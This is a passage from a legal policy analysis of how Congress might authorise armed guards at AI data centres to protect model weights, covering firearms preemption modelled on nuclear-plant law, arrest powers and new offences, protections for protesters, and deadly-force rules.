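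All eight licensees received only stand-alone preemption. None of these approvals gave a private guard a machine gun, although the NRC had complained in 2001 that state laws kept plants from having the weapons they needed. So far, section 161A has mainly protected existing weapons from new state bans.

A plant can also give up its preemption authority. Indian Point's owner applied to do so in July 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Reviews Safe License Changes for Nuclear Power Plants*, and the NRC ended the authority on 4 February 2026 (PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Nuclear Licenses with No Safety Risks* (2026)). Once a site's authority ends, state law applies to its guards' guns again. A statute for AI sites should therefore give the company a short period to remove weapons that would become illegal, particularly if the agency withdraws the authority suddenly after misconduct.

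### Which weapons should an AI statute cover?

Congress could copy the whole list of weapons in section 161A, including machine guns, or cover only handguns, shotguns and semi-automatic rifles with their magazines. The shorter list would suit AI sites better. It would let guards in Texas have rifles that state rules deny them, and guards in California have rifles and magazines that the state bans. It would also shorten the statute, because Congress could leave out the four federal provisions that concern only machine guns and similar weapons.

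The argument for giving guards machine guns is that trained raiders might bring them. But reactors face the same threat, and the operators of the six plants in New York and California asked only for preemption. A machine gun in a shared data centre also endangers other companies' staff. If an agency later found that a particular site needed machine guns, it could take the evidence to Congress.

### Automatic or by application?

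Under automatic preemption, any trained guard at a site could have the listed weapons from the day the site was designated. A company would not have to wait years for permission, and it could plan a campus without knowing what the state's gun laws would be when the campus opened.

Automatic preemption would displace state law even at sites that could be well protected without it. A developer with 30 serving sites might bring semi-automatic rifles into ten states without any official considering whether any particular site needed them. If the developer had to apply for preemption, it would have to explain what the state forbids and why that matters.

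The NRC's test of need would be difficult to copy for AI. At Nine Mile Point, NRC staff had an approved security plan and an official description of the attackers the plant had to defend against. AI sites have neither, so an agency could not tell whether a guard needed a rifle. The agency would first have to describe the threat that each class of site must withstand. RAND's security levels are a possible starting point, though they do not specify what weapons an attacker would carry.

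Requiring sites to apply for the override seems the better choice if Congress avoids the NRC's delays. The statute could take effect on a fixed date instead of waiting for guidelines. It could let the agency approve urgent applications by individual order while it writes the full rule, as the NRC eventually did. The Attorney General could have 90 days to object to the guidelines, after which they would take effect anyway. Background checks would apply only at sites that wanted the weapons, and the firearms rule would stay separate from rules about reporting cyberattacks.

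### Could states recognise each other's licences?

The Armored Car Industry Reciprocity Act of 1993 (15 U.S.C. 5901 to 5904) takes a milder approach. Armoured-car crews carry cash and other valuables across state lines, and without the act they could need a separate gun licence for each state they entered. Under the act, a crew member licensed in the state where he mainly works may carry the weapons that licence covers in every other state while working for the company. The licensing state must require training and a criminal record check. The act overrides inconsistent state laws, but states still decide who gets a licence.

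A similar law for AI sites would be easier to defend, because the states would keep their role and no new federal regulator would have to approve guns. But it would do little for most guards, who stay in one place. A guard at a Texas campus works mainly in Texas, so his licence would come from Texas, and it would not cover a rifle. Letting a company choose the licensing state would be worse, because it could license all its guards in whichever state had the shortest training course.

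Reciprocity would help couriers who carry drives between states, and guards whom a company sends to another site for a few weeks after an encryption key leaks. These needs are narrow enough for a short clause alongside preemption. Reciprocity could replace preemption only if Congress decided that the states' existing limits on weapons were good enough for AI sites.

### Does Congress have the power?

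Article VI of the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so the main question is whether Congress has the power to pass the statute. Congress would rely mostly on its power to regulate interstate commerce, which has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down an earlier federal ban on guns near schools because having a gun there was not an economic activity. A statute for armed guards at AI sites is easier to defend, because the guards are paid to protect a business that sells its services across the country. For sites that do military work, Congress could also rely on its defence powers.

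Nuclear plants also benefit from the NRC's exclusive authority over nuclear safety, which Heflin (2023) describes in *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power*. Federal law overrides a state law that rests on concerns about radiological safety, or that has a "direct and substantial" effect on the safety of building and running a plant. The federal government has no such exclusive authority over AI, and California already regulates frontier developers. An AI statute would therefore have to list the state laws it overrides, since courts would have little reason to infer that it overrides others.

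Congress also cannot make state officials carry out a federal program. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a federal law could not require local sheriffs to run background checks on gun buyers. An AI statute could not order Texas to issue rifle licences to guards, but it could directly give guards the right to possess rifles, as section 161A does, and have a federal agency run the background checks.

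Even if Congress has the power to override state firearms laws, doing so raises a federalism objection. States have traditionally decided who may carry which guns, and New York's elected legislature chose to ban some of them. Federal preemption would let a private company's guards carry those guns there anyway. This objection is stronger for AI sites than for reactors, because the federal government already regulates nuclear safety and many data centres stand among offices and homes. It is strongest against automatic preemption, where nobody has to show that the state's law is a problem. Congress could partly address the objection by giving the state's governor 60 days to comment on each application, which section 161A does not require.

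## What arrest powers should the guards have, and for which crimes?

If Congress only overrode state gun laws, guards at AI sites would have better weapons but no federal power to arrest anyone, like guards at private reactors. To give them arrest power, Congress would have to decide which crimes the power covers. DOE has already made that decision for its own guards.

### How DOE limits its guards

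Section 161k allows arrests under a broad group of federal laws. DOE's regulation *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* narrows the group, in section 1047.4, to a closed list of 28 entries. A few crimes appear twice, once as a felony and once as a misdemeanour. Twenty entries, including theft, sabotage, explosives, forged passes and civil disorder, apply only when the crime involves federal property in the custody of DOE or its contractors. The other eight come from the Atomic Energy Act and cover crimes such as passing on secret nuclear data, trespassing on DOE sites and photographing them.

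As under section 161k, a guard can arrest someone for a listed felony on reasonable grounds, but for a listed misdemeanour only if he sees it himself. A guard who finds a hole in the fence and a stranger walking away on the other side therefore cannot arrest the stranger for trespass, because trespass is a misdemeanour and the guard did not see it.

For any other crime, the guard has to call the police or federal agents unless he has arrest power from another source. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lists three possible sources: the state's law on citizen's arrest, a state commission as a peace officer, and deputation by the US Marshals Service or another federal agency.

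*Exercise of arrest authority* (2014), section 1047.5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, governs how a guard makes an arrest. The guard should say who he is and tell the suspect that she is under arrest, unless that would be useless or dangerous. He may search her, and the area within her reach, for weapons and evidence. He then has to tell her of her right not to incriminate herself, and hand her over to marshals, the FBI or local police as soon as practicable. Until then he should not question her unless safety or security requires it, for example to find a bomb, or the investigators have approved it.

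In 2015, DOE gave guards who are federal employees the power to arrest people for one more crime, which is assaulting, resisting or impeding federal officers under 18 U.S.C. 111 (Federal Register, 2015). DOE said its federal agents needed the power to protect shipments of nuclear weapons, and put the change into effect on the day of publication without asking for public comment. Contractors' guards can still arrest people for the older crimes on the list, but DOE gave no reason for not giving them the new power.

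Almost all guards at AI sites would be company employees or contractors, so the 2015 rule suggests they should not have this power either. They would lose little, because a guard who is punched can already make a citizen's arrest in Texas or California. The federal crime also covers people who only impede or interfere with an officer, which could include someone sitting in a driveway.

### Why the list does not fit model weights

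Congress could not apply DOE's list to AI sites unchanged. Most of the crimes on it involve property of the United States, while the weights, the servers and usually the building belong to companies. The Atomic Energy Act entries protect only nuclear secrets and DOE's own sites. So nothing on the list covers an engineer who walks out of an AI company with a drive that holds a frontier model.

Other federal crimes do protect private companies. The table applies the closest ones to a person a guard catches inside a server hall.

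| Crime | What the guard needs grounds to believe | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | The person took or copied a secret, or tried to, for someone else's economic benefit and knowing that the owner would suffer | An employee who wants to publish the weights free of charge, and an intruder whose purpose is unclear |
| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | The person took or tried to take a secret, intending or knowing that a foreign government or its agent would benefit | Almost everyone at the moment of arrest, because the guard does not know who sent them |
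| Computer intrusion (18 U.S.C. 1030) | The person got into a computer, or a part of one, without permission | An engineer with a valid login, and a thief who pulls out a drive without logging in |
| Arson and bombing (18 U.S.C. 844(i)) | The person damaged or tried to damage a business's property with fire or explosives | A saboteur with a hammer or a bucket of water |
| Sabotage of defence material (18 U.S.C. 2155) | The person damaged defence material or premises, intending to obstruct national defence | Thieves, and probably saboteurs at purely commercial sites |

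Theft of trade secrets is the most useful of these. It is a felony punishable by up to ten years in prison, and it covers copying and attempts as well as taking. If an engineer's account copies a whole model to a portable drive and a guard finds the drive in her bag, he has good grounds to arrest her. He does not need proof of her motive, because he can infer it from what she did. But the inference is weaker for the employee whom RAND worried about, who takes weights because of her beliefs. If she says she is going to put the model on the internet, her lawyer can argue that she never meant to benefit anyone economically.

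The law on computer intrusion is weakest against employees. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a Georgia police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. By the same reasoning, an engineer who may open the weights for her work does not exceed her authorised access by opening them to steal them. Simple intrusion to obtain information is also a misdemeanour unless there is an aggravating factor, such as a motive of financial gain. Under DOE's approach, a guard could arrest someone for a simple intrusion only if the guard saw it happen.

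The ordinary federal law on moving stolen goods across state lines is not a safe substitute. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the convictions of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had uploaded Goldman Sachs's trading software to a server in Germany. The court held that purely intangible code was not "goods" under the stolen-goods law, and that the trade-secret law did not apply because the software was not for sale. Congress rewrote the trade-secret law within the year to close that gap.

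The hardest case is an intruder whose purpose is unclear. A guard might find a man with a false badge among the servers at night. The man has no storage drive and has touched nothing, and he could be a spy, a copper thief, a journalist or a protester. Entering a private building without permission is generally not a federal crime, so the guard could not arrest him for a federal offence unless his equipment or behaviour pointed to theft or sabotage.

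### The crimes the NRC asked for

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced the same problem in 2001, because private reactors are not federal property either. Its draft would have let guards enforce the federal laws that applied to the facilities the NRC designated. In the same package, the NRC proposed two new crimes. Both were long-standing proposals in their own right, but they would also have given the guards more crimes to arrest people for.

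One amendment extended section 229 of the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts weapons and explosives at the NRC's own sites, to every site the NRC licenses. The amendment's heading mentioned only dangerous weapons, but section 229 also lets the NRC make rules on entry, and DOE lists it as a trespass offence. The amendment could therefore have made trespassing at a private reactor a federal crime.

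The other covered sabotage. Anyone who "intentionally and willfully" destroyed or physically damaged a licensed reactor, its fuel, a waste site or an enrichment plant would face up to 20 years in prison, or up to life if someone died. Attempts and conspiracies counted too. Damage to a plant still under construction counted only if it could affect public health and safety once the plant was running.

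Congress enacted versions of both crimes in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, but gave private guards no power to arrest for them.

An AI statute should keep the 2001 draft's limit on place, which let private guards arrest a suspect only in the area of the offence or in direct flight from it. That area is harder to define when the offence is copying, because an engineer in San Francisco who copies weights from a machine in Texas arguably commits the offence in both places. The statute could avoid this problem by basing the arrest power on the suspect's location. A guard could then arrest her on the designated premises, including the car park, or while she runs from them. The FBI would be responsible for the case once she had driven home.

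### What AI offences could say

An AI statute would need its own short list of crimes. Four would cover the cases above.

1. Taking weights. It would be a felony to copy, send, remove or possess a usable copy of covered weights, knowing that the company had not allowed the copy to leave its systems. The motive would not matter for the arrest, though a court could give a longer sentence to someone who worked for a foreign government.
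2. Bringing in weapons or tools for theft. It would be a misdemeanour to carry a gun, an explosive or a device made to capture keys or copy weights into the protected area, where signs forbid it. It would be a felony if the person meant to use it to steal, injure or destroy. An ordinary phone would not count.
3. Sabotage. It would be a felony to damage the machines that hold the weights, or the power, cooling and fire systems that serve them, with the aim of disabling the site or destroying the model.
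4. Entering the protected area. It would be a misdemeanour to enter the locked part of the building that holds the weights, knowing that one has no permission. It would be a felony to do so with intent to steal, damage or tamper.

The most important part of the first offence is that it covers possession as well as copying. Copying may take 17 minutes, so a guard who arrives an hour later has missed it. If possession is also a crime, an engineer carrying the copy to her car is still committing the offence and is still in the area where it is happening. Possessing plutonium without permission is already a felony.

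The first offence also raises a concern the justices had in *Van Buren*, that a broad reading of the computer law would turn everyday breaches of an employer's rules into crimes. If any breach of a company's data policy made a copy unlawful, the company would in effect be writing federal criminal law. The offence should therefore cover only weights that leave the company's control, so that saving a model in the wrong internal folder remains a matter between an engineer and her manager.

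The sabotage offence should be narrower than the NRC's, which set no minimum amount of damage and so arguably covered someone who sprayed paint on a reactor's outer wall. The NRC's condition on construction sites is worth keeping in some form, perhaps to cover people who hide a device in a wall that will later surround the servers.

Even if the statute created new crimes, guards would still need reasonable grounds for an arrest, and at AI sites those grounds will often come from software. Suppose staff make 20,000 large transfers a year and one is a theft. If the company's monitoring catches every theft but also flags one in 1,000 legitimate transfers, it will raise about 20 false alarms for each real one, so the chance that a flagged transfer is a theft is less than 5 percent. A guard should have more evidence than an alarm before arresting an engineer, such as a drive in her bag or her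 manager's confirmation that she had no reason to make the copy. The agency could specify in its guidelines how much weight guards may give an alarm.

A guard who uses a federal arrest power would probably have to respect the constitutional limits that bind the police. DOE's steps therefore suit AI sites well, with an added rule for digital devices. The guard could take a suspect's drive or phone to stop her from destroying it, but he should leave any search of its contents to investigators. The Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone.

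### Railway police and detention

Private companies already employ people with much wider powers than these. A railway police officer works for the railway but holds a police commission from a state. Under 49 U.S.C. 28101, the officer also has the powers of a local police officer in any other state where the railway owns property, but only to protect the railway's staff, passengers, property or cargo, or defence shipments.

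Congress could copy this arrangement for AI companies without creating any new crimes, since the officers would enforce state laws on theft, burglary and trespass. States would decide who was fit for a commission. Railways have employed people with police powers for well over a century, which weakens the claim that no private company should ever do so.

The railroad police model fits AI sites less well than trains. Trains cross state lines, so their police need powers that apply in each state, while most data-centre guards stay in one place. The company would depend on a state being willing to commission its guards. State theft laws may also leave it unclear whether a copied file is property. Most importantly, a commission would let guards enforce all of state criminal law, including trespass at the outer fence, which is much more power than they need to protect weights.

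At the other extreme, Congress could give guards no arrest power and let them only detain a suspect until the police come. Many states similarly let shopkeepers hold a suspected shoplifter for a reasonable time. The legal difference between such detention and arrest is small. DOE's rule defines arrest to include "detaining" someone in a way that shows an intention to take them into custody. For guards at the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the Code of Federal Regulations defines arrest as restricting a person's movement so that a reasonable person would not feel free to leave, and it excludes only a brief, consensual detention to ask who the person is. An engineer whom a guard holds in an office for 40 minutes is under arrest by either definition.

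A detention law would therefore still have to settle which crimes count and how sure the guard must be. The useful part of the idea is its limit on how long guards can hold a suspect. Congress could let guards arrest for the four offences and require them to call the FBI or police at once. If no officer took over within, say, two hours, the guards would have to let the suspect go, although they could keep a drive that belongs to the company. DOE's guards already do something close to this, but their rule is "as soon as practicable" instead of a fixed deadline.

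### Arrests of protesters

The strongest objection to an arrest power concerns the entry offence. Data centres are unpopular and attract protests, and the guards work for the companies people are protesting against.

By early August 2026, police had already arrested at least 37 people for protesting against data centres, according to Morales (2026) in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*. Most of them had been peaceful and had broken what the headline called "petty rules". In February, police in Claremore, Oklahoma, arrested the farmer Darren Blanchard for speaking too long at a public meeting on data centres, according to 404 Media's *Bodycam Shows Moment Cops Arrested a Man for Speaking Too Long*. The city charged him with criminal trespass, which carries a $200 penalty, and he said he would fight the charge.

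Opponents also have reason to worry about monitoring. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a law enforcement document showing that police scan social media for posts against AI data centres.

Some of the hostility is dangerous. Gliha and Freeman (2026) found that local officials were facing threats. In June the authorities charged five people with conspiracy to commit murder over a plan to attack a martial arts event at the White House, and the group's grievances included data centres (Miami Herald 2026). Guards need to be able to stop people like that at an AI site. The offences on weapons and sabotage would let them do so, but would not apply to peaceful protesters.

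A protest in Memphis in May 2026 shows how much the wording matters. MLK50, a local non-profit newsroom, reported that seven people lay across the main driveway of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre for two hours. An employee's car drove at them and stopped less than ten feet away. Police officers asked them to leave, and one officer called the protest "a righteous cause" but said it was keeping police from more serious crimes. More than a dozen officers came, including at least two from a federal task force. The protesters left singing when their two hours were over, and MLK50 reported no arrests.

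That driveway could easily lead to a designated site. Wittenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center* on 6 May that Anthropic was taking over all the computing capacity there. If Congress had copied the rule on entering the oil reserve and applied it to the whole property, company guards could have arrested all seven protesters within minutes. Railway-style police could have done the same under state trespass law. An offence limited to the locked area around the weights would not have covered anyone in the driveway.

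The police in Memphis could decide that an arrest was not worth making. A company guard could too, but his employer loses money while the driveway is blocked. There is a fair argument for letting guards make these arrests, and the officer himself made part of it. Protests take up police time, and a company that could clear its own gate would leave officers free for other work. But the company can already ask people to leave and call the police if they refuse. Letting its own guards arrest them would save some time, but it would give one side of a political dispute the power to arrest the other.

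If federal guards could enforce state crimes, their power over protesters would grow whenever a state passed another law restricting protest. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *US Protest Law Tracker* describes a 2022 Alabama law that makes it a felony, punishable by one to ten years in prison, to interfere with critical infrastructure while trespassing. West Virginia's *HB 3504* (2025) punishes people who conspire to trespass at a critical infrastructure site if the trespass then takes place. Louisiana's *SB 251*, which passed in June 2026, counts some private data storage systems as critical infrastructure. By the center's count, states and Congress have considered 387 bills restricting peaceful assembly since 2017, and 61 have become law.

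A federal statute can answer most of the objection with a few clauses:

- Guards could enforce only the listed federal offences. The list would leave out two crimes on DOE's list, civil disorder and conspiracy, which could sweep in the organisers of a march.
- The entry offence would stop at the locked area. Roads, driveways, lawns and building sites with no weights would fall outside it.
- A person who entered without intent to steal, damage or tamper would first get a clear order to leave, and could go free by obeying it.
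- Opinions, social media posts and attendance at a protest could not count towards reasonable grounds.

The intent requirement has a precedent in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3093*, a bill that would rename the state's offence of trespassing at a nuclear facility, extend it to critical infrastructure, and require an intent to damage, destroy or tamper. A general promise to respect protest would give protesters less protection. The *Critical Infrastructure Security Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts laws for conservative state legislators, sets out to preserve "lawful protest", journalism and labour activity. But people who block a driveway on private land are usually trespassing, so a lawful-protest clause would not protect them.

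These limits would also hold in a much larger protest. In November 2026 demonstrators broke into the building site of a new Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam and climbed a crane, and the police detained between 150 and 200 people on suspicion of trespassing (NDTV's *Protesters Climb Crane, Set Off Flares At Microsoft Data Centre Site* (2026)). At a similar site in Texas, the federal offences would not apply to the climbers, and the local police would deal with them under state law. If the centre were running and some of the crowd forced their way into the server hall, guards could order them out and arrest those who refused. Because a thief could use such a crowd as cover, guards would do better to secure the inner door than to clear protesters from the grounds.

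A drawback of the narrow entry offence is that guards could release someone scouting the site for a later raid. A guard in Texas who finds a man between the fence and the building, with no weapon or suspicious equipment, would still have to walk him to the gate and call the police.

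## When should the guards be allowed to use deadly force?

If a suspect ignores an arrest and keeps walking, guards can block his way or wrestle him to the ground, but armed guards also need to know whether they may shoot. Federal agencies have written three rules on this for guards at nuclear and oil sites. All three let a guard shoot to save a life, but only the rule for the Department of Energy's nuclear sites lets him shoot just to stop a theft.

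### Three federal rules

The nuclear rule is section 1047.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It defines deadly force as force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious bodily harm. A guard may use it only in "extreme necessity", when lesser means have failed or he cannot reasonably use them. At least one of these circumstances must also apply:

1. The guard reasonably believes that he is in imminent danger of death or serious harm.
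2. Someone is about to commit a serious offence that puts other people in such danger, for example by blowing up an occupied building.
3. Someone is trying to steal, sabotage or take control of a nuclear weapon.
4. Someone is trying to do the same with special nuclear material, at a place or in a shipment with at least a "Category II" quantity. That is roughly a kilogram of highly enriched uranium or half a kilogram of plutonium.
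5. A suspect is escaping after one of these offences, is using a weapon or explosive to escape, or otherwise poses a significant threat of death or serious harm unless guards catch him at once.

The guard must shout a warning first if he can, and he may never fire a warning shot.

In the third and fourth circumstances, the thief does not have to threaten anyone. A guard could shoot an unarmed technician who was running off with plutonium if nothing less would stop her. DOE explains in a footnote that it considers these offences in themselves to pose a significant threat of death or serious harm. The danger is that someone will use the material in a bomb, perhaps months later. Category II starts well below the amount needed for a bomb, so DOE allows deadly force even when the thief would have to find more material elsewhere to build one.

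The list omits nuclear secrets, although the rule applies to guards who protect classified matter. In December 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission's security manual supported the use of firearms against the theft or compromise of classified information, according to an extract that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission enclosed with its 1980 letter to the industry. Under the current rule, a guard may arrest an unarmed employee who walks out with a copy of a warhead design, but he may not shoot her only to keep the design inside. Model weights are more like a warhead design than like plutonium, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals behind.

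Under the second rule, the NRC's 1978 position, private guards must match an intruder's force and may shoot only in defence of life. The Security Agency Study, which the NRC relied on, predicted that most attempts to steal plutonium would involve threats against the guards, who could then shoot in self-defence. The study also quoted the Defense Department's much tougher order for nuclear weapons, which called for "all possible actions", including deadly force, to keep unauthorised people away from them. The study said that whether to adopt a similar rule for private plants was a difficult question outside its scope.

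The NRC now describes the guards' job in stronger terms. According to the Wyoming news site WyoFile, guards at power reactors have orders to "detect, assess, interdict and neutralize" threats. Ryan Alexander, an NRC official, told Wyoming legislators that guards must assume their attackers are willing to kill and to die. The 1978 position still allows deadly force against such attackers, but not against an unarmed thief.

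DOE wrote the third rule in 1991 for the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Under section 1049.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a guard there may use deadly force only if he reasonably believes it necessary to protect himself or someone else at the reserve from an imminent threat of death or serious harm. The rule has no clause about protecting the oil or about escaping suspects. If an arsonist sets fire to an empty pump house and runs, the guard may chase him but may not shoot unless the arsonist still threatens someone.

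DOE wrote both the nuclear and the oil rule, and the two differ on when guards may use deadly force to protect property that matters to national security. Plutonium, unlike oil, can be made into a weapon that kills a great many people. Price does not explain the difference, since the reserve's oil is worth billions of dollars. Congress would have to decide whether any model weights are dangerous enough to be treated like plutonium.

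### The constitutional limit

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a police officer may use deadly force to prevent an escape only if he has probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious physical injury to him or to others. He must also give a warning where feasible. In that case, a Memphis officer had shot Edward Garner, a 15-year-old, as he climbed a fence to get away from a house he had burgled. The officer was reasonably sure that the boy was unarmed, and Garner had taken ten dollars and a purse. Tennessee law allowed the police to use all necessary means to arrest a fleeing felon, but the court held that shooting a suspect is a seizure, which must be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment.

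DOE's footnote uses almost the same words, probably to fit its plutonium rule within this limit. The Supreme Court has never decided whether an agency can satisfy *Garner* by declaring a whole class of thefts life-threatening. Judges would probably give such a finding some deference but would still ask whether it was reasonable. It is easy to explain to a court how stolen plutonium could lead to mass death, but it would be much harder to do so for most stolen weights.

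*Garner* does not usually bind private guards, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government. In *People v. Couch* (1990), Michigan's Supreme Court held that *Garner* had not changed the state's criminal law for a private citizen who shot a fleeing car thief. Today, state law alone likewise determines whether an ordinary guard at an AI company may shoot.

If Congress gave the guards arrest powers, courts would probably apply *Garner* to them. In *Romanski v. Detroit Entertainment* (2005), a federal appeals court considered the case of a casino security officer who had detained a 72-year-old woman for picking up a five-cent token. The casino was private, but Michigan had given its licensed guards the same arrest power on the premises as the police. The court held that the officer was acting for the state and that the Constitution applied to her. A guard under a federal AI statute would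 have a narrower arrest power, covering only a few crimes, but he would still be using an authority that Congress gave him and that ordinary citizens lack.

A statute that only let guards have rifles would be less likely to have this effect, because private people already own rifles. Congress should settle the matter itself rather than leave it to the courts. It could write the *Garner* limit into the statute and apply it to every guard who uses any of the new powers.

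The federal limit could be stricter than current Texas law, which in some cases allows deadly force to stop a burglar from escaping with tangible property. A guard with the new arrest power who shot an unarmed burglar might have a defence in a Texas criminal court but still have violated the Fourth Amendment.

### Does section 161A displace state law on shootings?

Section 161A overrides state laws that prohibit the "use" of the listed weapons. A guard on trial for manslaughter could argue that the state was punishing him for using an NRC-approved rifle to defend a reactor.

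The argument that section 161A overrides state manslaughter law is weak. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2019 guidelines and 2023 rule both describe the overridden laws as state, local and certain federal "firearms laws". Manslaughter is not a firearms offence, because the law applies equally to a guard who kills someone with a baton. If section 161A displaced it, a guard would have more protection after killing an intruder with a gun than with a baton. Courts also expect Congress to speak clearly before it displaces ordinary state criminal law, and one word in a list about guns is not very clear. The override more plausibly covers a state or city ban on firing a rifle within city limits, which does concern the use of firearms.

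The guidelines also do not specify when a guard may shoot. They cover background checks, training, inventories and transport, and they require that he use the weapons only in his official duties. They end with a disclaimer that nobody may rely on them to create enforceable rights in a civil or criminal case.

Section 161A does not give guards at private reactors the protection from state prosecution that the NRC had wanted, so they still need a defence under state law if they shoot someone.

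### Wyoming's bill for reactor guards

Some states have filled the gap with their own laws. Section 13-4903 of Arizona's criminal code, for example, gives armed nuclear guards a specific justification for using deadly force in self-defence, in defence of others and to prevent listed crimes, including murder, armed robbery and terrorism.

TerraPower, which is building a reactor near Kemmerer, Wyoming, asked the state for a similar law on 22 May 2025. Its security manager, Melissa Darlington, told a legislative committee that Wyoming law gave guards no clear authority to do what the NRC required of them, and that they might hesitate as a result. WyoFile reported that Senator Chris Rothfuss, a Democrat, was uneasy about giving private citizens a right to use lethal force on behalf of a corporation instead of the public. He also wanted to make sure the protection ended when a guard went off duty.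 The county sheriff said TerraPower would have more guards than the county had law enforcement officers.

The committee endorsed a draft on 29 July. *TerraPower Nuclear Security Force Could Get Legal Protection Under Wyoming Bill* (Madison, 2025) reported that guards had never used lethal force to protect a nuclear plant in the United States. That supports the NRC's old view that the need for more protection was unproven, but it also means that no court has had to decide how the state rules apply to such a shooting.

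The Wyoming Legislature's *Protection of nuclear facilities* (2026), Senate File 3, would have applied only to guards whom the state had certified as peace officers and who worked under an NRC-approved security plan. Inside the fenced "protected area", a guard could use deadly force if he reasonably believed it necessary for any of these purposes:

- to defend himself or someone else from deadly force
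- to prevent murder, manslaughter, aggravated assault, kidnapping, robbery, arson, burglary or criminal entry
- to prevent radiological sabotage or the theft of special nuclear material

The second group goes much further than DOE's rule. In Wyoming, criminal entry is the misdemeanour of knowingly entering a building without authority. The bill still required the guard to reasonably believe that deadly force was necessary, but it did not require the intruder to be dangerous. If Congress copied this wording for AI sites, a guard could claim a right to shoot someone for walking into a building they knew was off limits.

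The bill also said that a guard who followed these rules "shall not be liable under civil or criminal law". It did not extend this protection to his employer, although for detention it gave a defence to the guard, his employer and the plant's owner. Senator Tara Nethercott, a Republican, had asked TerraPower in July whether it wanted immunity too, since it was the one that a dead person's family would sue. The company's representative said he would have to ask its lawyers.

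On 9 February 2026 the Wyoming Senate voted 31 to 0 against introducing the bill. *Wyoming Lawmakers Vote Down Nuclear Waste Referendum And Nuclear Cop Bill* (Madison, 2026) reports that Nethercott said the state's nuclear companies had asked the legislature to drop the bill because new federal rules would address their concerns. The NRC's spokesperson pointed to a rewrite of the agency's security rules.

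The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published that proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements*, on 26 June 2026. Its summary of the main changes covers access checks, cybersecurity, incident reports and training, among other things, but none of these would settle when a guard may shoot. The NRC's main aim is to reduce the burden on companies, and it expects the industry to save between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The proposal could leave some reactors without guards of their own. *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says owners could dismiss their armed responders and rely on local police.

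An AI company that waited for federal regulators to protect its guards could be disappointed in the same way, so Congress would have to put the protection in the statute.

### Who could prosecute a guard?

The Constitution already gives federal officers some protection from state prosecution. In 1889 David Neagle, a deputy US marshal, shot and killed a man who had attacked Supreme Court Justice Stephen Field in a California railway station. California charged Neagle with murder. In *In re Neagle* (1890), the Supreme Court ordered his release because federal law had authorised him to protect the justice and he had done no more than was necessary and proper.

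It is uncertain whether a private guard could use this defence. Guards at DOE's sites have a stronger claim, since they work under a federal contract and protect federal property. A guard at an AI company's own campus would only be following federal rules, as airline mechanics and meat packers do. In *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company does not "act under" a federal officer merely by complying with detailed federal regulation. That case was about moving lawsuits from state to federal court, but a prosecutor could make a similar argument against a guard's claim to immunity.

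The statute could give guards a complete defence to state charges if they complied with the federal rule on deadly force, and let them have a federal judge decide whether they did. The state could still prosecute a guard who broke the rule. This protects guards less than blanket immunity would, and it gives them a good reason to learn the rule.

The Supreme Court has made it very difficult to sue people for damages directly under the Constitution. In *Minneci v. Pollard* (2012), it refused to let a prisoner bring such a claim against employees of a privately run federal prison, partly because he could sue under state law instead. If an AI statute also barred state claims, the family of someone whom a guard had wrongly shot might have nobody to sue. Congress could shield the guard from personal liability and make the company pay, which would answer the question that Nethercott asked. The company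 chooses and supervises the guards and profits from the weights, so it has the means and the incentive to prevent wrongful shootings.

### An unarmed intruder with a bag of drives

Suppose a guard sees a man without a badge leaving a server hall at two in the morning with a bag of storage drives. The drives may hold the weights of a frontier model. The man has no visible weapon. The guard orders him to stop, but he keeps walking towards an outside door.

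Under the offences proposed earlier, the guard could arrest the man if he had reasonable grounds to believe the bag held a usable copy. The guard could block the door, call for help, lock the exits and use physical force. DOE's rule on non-deadly force allows as much as is reasonable and necessary to make the arrest or prevent an escape, but verbal abuse alone never justifies force.

The guard could not shoot. The man is not threatening anyone, so neither the NRC's 1978 position nor the oil reserve's rule allows it, and DOE's nuclear rule does not cover weights. If the man pulled out a knife, or seemed about to, all three would allow the guard to defend himself.

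The table changes one fact at a time and asks what would happen if Congress added weights to DOE's list beside plutonium.

| What changes | Life-only rule (NRC in 1978, oil reserve) | DOE's nuclear rule, if it covered weights | Would shooting keep the weights safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | May not shoot | May shoot if he reasonably believes the weights are there and nothing less will work | Only if no other copy has left |
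| The drives are encrypted and the keys are elsewhere | May not shoot | May not shoot if he knows this | They are already safe |
| The man has already sent a copy over the network | May not shoot | Might be able to shoot as the man escapes | No |
| He belongs to an armed team | May shoot while the team puts lives in danger | May shoot then, and also if they use weapons to escape | Possibly |
| The model could help someone build a biological weapon | May not shoot | Same as in the first row | Only if no other copy has left |

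A guard has no reason to shoot someone to stop the theft of an encrypted drive, but the guard may not know which drives are encrypted. A company could solve this by encrypting every drive in the building. That would also protect the technicians who remove failed drives. If a hall has 20,000 drives and one in 100 fails each year, technicians take out about four a week. Eventually one of them will forget his badge, and a guard could mistake him for a thief.

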